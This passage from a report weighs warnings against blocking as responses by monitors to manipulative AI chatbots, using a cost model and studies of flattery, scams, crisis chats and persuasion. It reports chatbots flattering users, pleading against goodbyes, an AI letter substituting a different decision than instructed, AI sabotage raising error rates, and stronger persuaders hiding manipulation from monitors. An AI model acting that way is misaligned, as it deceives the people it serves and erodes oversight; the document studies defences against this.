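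These figures show when advice is better than nothing, but not when blocking is better than advice. That depends on how the warden's success divides between detection and heeding, which the experiment did not measure. Suppose that the warden wrongly flags 20% of honest conversations, that a wrongful block costs as much as following a false warning, and that manipulation costs ten times as much as either. The two combinations of detection and heed rates considered earlier then give very different answers:

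| Detection rate | Heed rate | Extra bad decisions that blocking prevents, per 100 manipulative conversations | Blocking wins when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 56% | 27 | 4% |
| 60% | 89% | 4 | 21% |

A company could not tell from the warden's headline result alone which row applied to its product. It would need to log what the monitor detected and what users did next.

### Example: SHIELD

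In the test by Ben-Zion and colleagues, SHIELD, the monitor for companion chatbots, detected 59.4% of inappropriate replies and wrongly flagged 5.1% of appropriate ones. Because 12.9% of the replies in the test were inappropriate, 63.3% of its interventions were correct. Inappropriate replies could be much rarer in ordinary use, and if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a smaller share of interventions would then be correct.

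Suppose it is 1%. Of 10,000 replies, 100 would be inappropriate and SHIELD would flag about 59 of them. It would also flag about 505 of the 9,900 acceptable replies. About nine in ten interventions would then be wrong:

505 / (505 + 59) ≈ 90%

For even half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.1% to 0.6%.

A monitor that is usually wrong can still be useful if its mistakes do little harm. With these figures, blocking is better than no monitor when the average harm from an inappropriate reply (*m* × *L*) is more than 8.5 times the harm from a wrongful block. Replacing a goodbye could easily pass this test, but closing the chat on a lonely person probably would not. If people heeded 60% of correct warnings, blocking would be better than warning only if the average harm from an inappropriate reply were more than about 21 times the extra harm from a wrongful block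 (B − g·C). Nobody has measured how much harm inappropriate replies do, so an operator would have to guess.

### Six threats compared

The formula leaves out some things that matter, such as whether a person is able to use a warning. The table compares six threats by how easily people can undo the result, how clear the harm is, how much time they have to reflect, what condition they are in and how well monitors detect the problem. The entries are judgements and not measurements.

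| Threat | Can people undo it? | Is the harm clear? | Time to reflect | Condition of the person | Detection | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased advice | Often, but not after sharing private files | Yes, if the facts can be checked | Usually enough | Usually able to judge | Fair | Warn, and hold irreversible actions |
| Political persuasion | Usually | No, people disagree about it | Usually plenty | Usually able to judge | Poor | Disclose the aim |
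| Flattery and dependence | Less easily over time | For pleading, yes; for praise, often not | Plenty, but habits form | Sometimes lonely or attached | Good for goodbyes, poor for praise | Replace pleading, and retrain the chatbot |
| Impersonation scams | Rarely | Yes | Little | Often frightened or emotionally involved | Poor for fake faces, better for payments | Warn, delay, then block the payment |
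| Crisis conversations | Sometimes never | Yes | Sometimes none | Judgement may be impaired | Good for direct statements, poor for hints | Block dangerous content and offer human help |
| Far stronger persuaders | Unknown | Possibly hidden | Possibly little | Anyone could be vulnerable | Probably worse | Limit what the AI can do |

### Biased advice

Warnings suit most biased advice because the person can check the facts and choose again. They work less well when people don't care much about being steered, as when shoppers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books despite a label. Blocking every biased book recommendation would still be excessive, because the shopper loses little.

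The case for a hold is stronger when an AI acts for the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI wrote a letter that carried out a different decision from the one it was told to. The letter suspended an arrangement, and some participants sent it although they said afterwards that they wanted to cancel the arrangement. The researchers asked about their intentions only after they sent the letter, so some may have changed their minds and others may not have noticed the substitution.

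A monitor could compare the letter with the user's instructions and ask for confirmation before the letter is sent, which would be a soft stop at the point where the mistake takes effect. This would be easier than judging whether the preceding conversation was manipulative, because the monitor would only have to compare two decisions. The experiment is another reason to avoid silent rewriting, since people may approve a text without noticing what has changed.

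### Political persuasion

Blocking political arguments has a serious drawback even when the monitor is right, because the audience loses the chance to judge them. People also disagree about which arguments are manipulative, and an opinion can change again after the next conversation. Disclosure therefore suits political arguments better than blocking does. Brief warnings roughly halved persuasion in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, and a disclosure of the chatbot's aim did the same in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, even though only 79.1% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards.

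In the cost model, a notice that appears before every political chat has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, because it warns people about every chatbot, whether manipulative or honest. Its value therefore depends on how many people reject good arguments because of it. A warning about ChatGPT's political bias had this effect, helping some people keep mistaken economic beliefs.

Warnings might also reduce trust in AI generally. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop. In the DISARM experiment, Smith and colleagues measured general trust before the conversation and again after telling participants about the manipulation. Trust fell both with and without DISARM, but belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. Some of this loss of trust may be justified, but it could also lead people to reject help from an honest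 assistant.

### Flattery and dependence

Warnings seem to do little against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a permanent banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw a version that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, or no banner.

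The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective, and feel slightly less inclined to use it again. But no banner significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right, or their willingness to apologise or make amends. People who read the explicit warnings felt about as understood and cared for as those who saw no banner, which may be why the flattery still worked.

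The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations. For the shorter flattery warning, the confidence intervals include improvements of up to 0.19 in how far people thought they were in the right and 0.17 in their willingness to make amends. A monitor that responds to the particular conflict, for instance by asking how the user's sister would describe the argument, might also do better than a fixed banner, but the researchers did not test this.

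If users almost never heed warnings, blocking is better under the cost model, provided that the monitor can recognise the problem and wrongful blocks do little harm. A chatbot pleading with a user who says goodbye meets both conditions. Praise usually doesn't, because people sometimes deserve it, and a chatbot that never encouraged anyone would be unpleasant to use. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot's behaviour so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before it takes the user's side. This leaves the monitor fewer messages to judge.

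### Impersonation scams

Blocking suits scams because the money is hard to recover and a persistent scammer can talk victims into ignoring a warning. The payment is a better point to intervene than the deepfake. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which deepfake detectors performed about 50% worse on real deepfakes than on the examples normally used to test them. A bank that relied on such a detector would miss many scams, and a scammer could avoid the detector by making an ordinary phone call.

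Most honest payments don't look suspicious, so a bank should start with a warning and delay only riskier payments. A longer block makes sense if the customer still intends to pay after someone has established that the recipient is an impostor.

### Crisis conversations

A chatbot should not give information on methods to someone who may be about to harm themselves, and a monitor has good reason to withhold that information if the chatbot does. Ending the conversation is riskier. Kim (2026), in *SLIP & ETHICS*, argues that abrupt refusals can make vulnerable people withdraw from a service they rely on. In the cost model, such withdrawal makes *B* large even when the monitor has correctly recognised a crisis. A safer block removes the dangerous content, keeps the conversation open and connects the person with human help.

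Detection is uneven. Kim tested an AI journaling system on 91 invented diary entries. For one character in crisis, who had only ten entries, a keyword search caught 40% of the suicidal entries and a language model caught all of them. When a different character wrote, "I wish tomorrow morning wouldn't come", every layer of the system missed it.

### Persuaders stronger than any tested

Future AI systems may be much more persuasive than those in the experiments. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. This increase is slow, but training a model on whether it convinced people can add to it, and users' growing dependence on AI may too. In another experiment they summarise, an AI that tried to sabotage people's work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points in 30 minutes,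 even though participants had money at stake.

A stronger persuader might talk people out of heeding warnings, which would favour blocking. If the heed rate fell from 60% to 20%, people would ignore 80% of correct warnings instead of 40%, which would double the left side of the formula. But the same persuader might also be better at hiding its manipulation from the monitor. If the detection rate halved too, the left side would return to its original value. A stronger persuader therefore strengthens the case for blocking only if it raises the share of ignored warnings by a larger factor than it cuts the detection rate.

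The safest limits on such a system don't depend on recognising manipulation. A company could deny the AI access to payments, or require a second person who has not talked to it to approve important decisions. These limits apply to honest systems too, so they also hinder legitimate work. They suit a few high-stakes actions much better than everyday conversation.

### Designs that escalate

A single monitor can warn when the evidence is weak, delay an action when the evidence gets stronger or the stakes rise, and block only when the evidence is strong and the stakes are high.

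SHIELD's figures show how evidence can build up. If 1% of chatbots were manipulative in every reply, one flag would raise the probability that a particular chatbot was manipulative to about 11%. A second flag on the next reply would raise it to 58%, and a third to 94%. Each flag multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

0.594 / 0.051 ≈ 11.6

This calculation assumes that SHIELD's mistakes are independent. A monitor that misreads a friendly chatbot's style once will probably misread it again, so three flags are weaker evidence than calculated. The flags also need to come close together, because at a false-alarm rate of 5.1%, an honest chatbot would get two or three flags over 50 replies.

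The system in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) similarly scores a whole conversation. It tracks how far the conversation drifts from its original purpose, how much sensitive information builds up and whether the chatbot becomes more willing to comply. When the score crosses a threshold, the system can warn, add friction or apply stricter rules. Mishra and colleagues built it to catch people who misuse a chatbot, but a monitor could use the same approach to detect a chatbot that gradually increases pressure on a person.

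Kim's journaling system also escalates, from no response to a gentle check-in to an alert that shows crisis resources. Three consecutive days of check-ins trigger the alert. Even the alert is advisory, because the user can always continue writing.

The system also shows that escalation fails if the first step never happens. Over eight days, one invented diarist slept two to four hours a night, spent more than $1,500 on impulse and stopped taking medication. The system did not respond on any of those days, because the entries were cheerful and it treated the energy as healthy. After Kim added tags for such behaviour, GPT-5, the most capable model tested, caught six of the eight days without flagging any of ten entries from a healthy, energetic character. But it took 75 seconds per entry, compared with three for the smallest model, which makes it too slow for a live chat, though acceptable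 for a diary.

The middle step, a delay, can be short. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists existing designs that use delays, including one that hides an AI's suggestion for 30 seconds so that users can form their own view first. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of security interfaces in which briefly blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Delays work best just before an action. They are less useful mid-conversation, where the user may wait and then read the same manipulative message.

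An escalating monitor also needs a way to de-escalate. Otherwise, a few early false alarms could leave an honest chatbot restricted for the rest of the conversation. A visible reset after a human review would fix this, as would letting old flags expire.

### No direct comparison so far

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a warning or a block against the same manipulative AI. AI Watchdog came closest by comparing a required reply with a warning people could dismiss, and it found no significant difference in how well they protected people. But the required reply was only a soft stop, and the manipulative message stayed on the screen. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a simulated scam call with three groups, one of which received no AI alerts. It was designed to test how the presentation of the AI's predictions affected people's responses, such as their intention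 to hang up, not what happens when a system ends the call for them.

A proper comparison would give every group the same detector and vary only the response: none, a private warning, a block that the user can override, and a block that the user cannot override. The chatbot should be able to try again after a block, as a real one would. If manipulation succeeded 30% of the time with a warning and 20% with a block, a trial would need about 290 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need at least as many conversations with honest chatbots to measure the harm from wrongful blocks.
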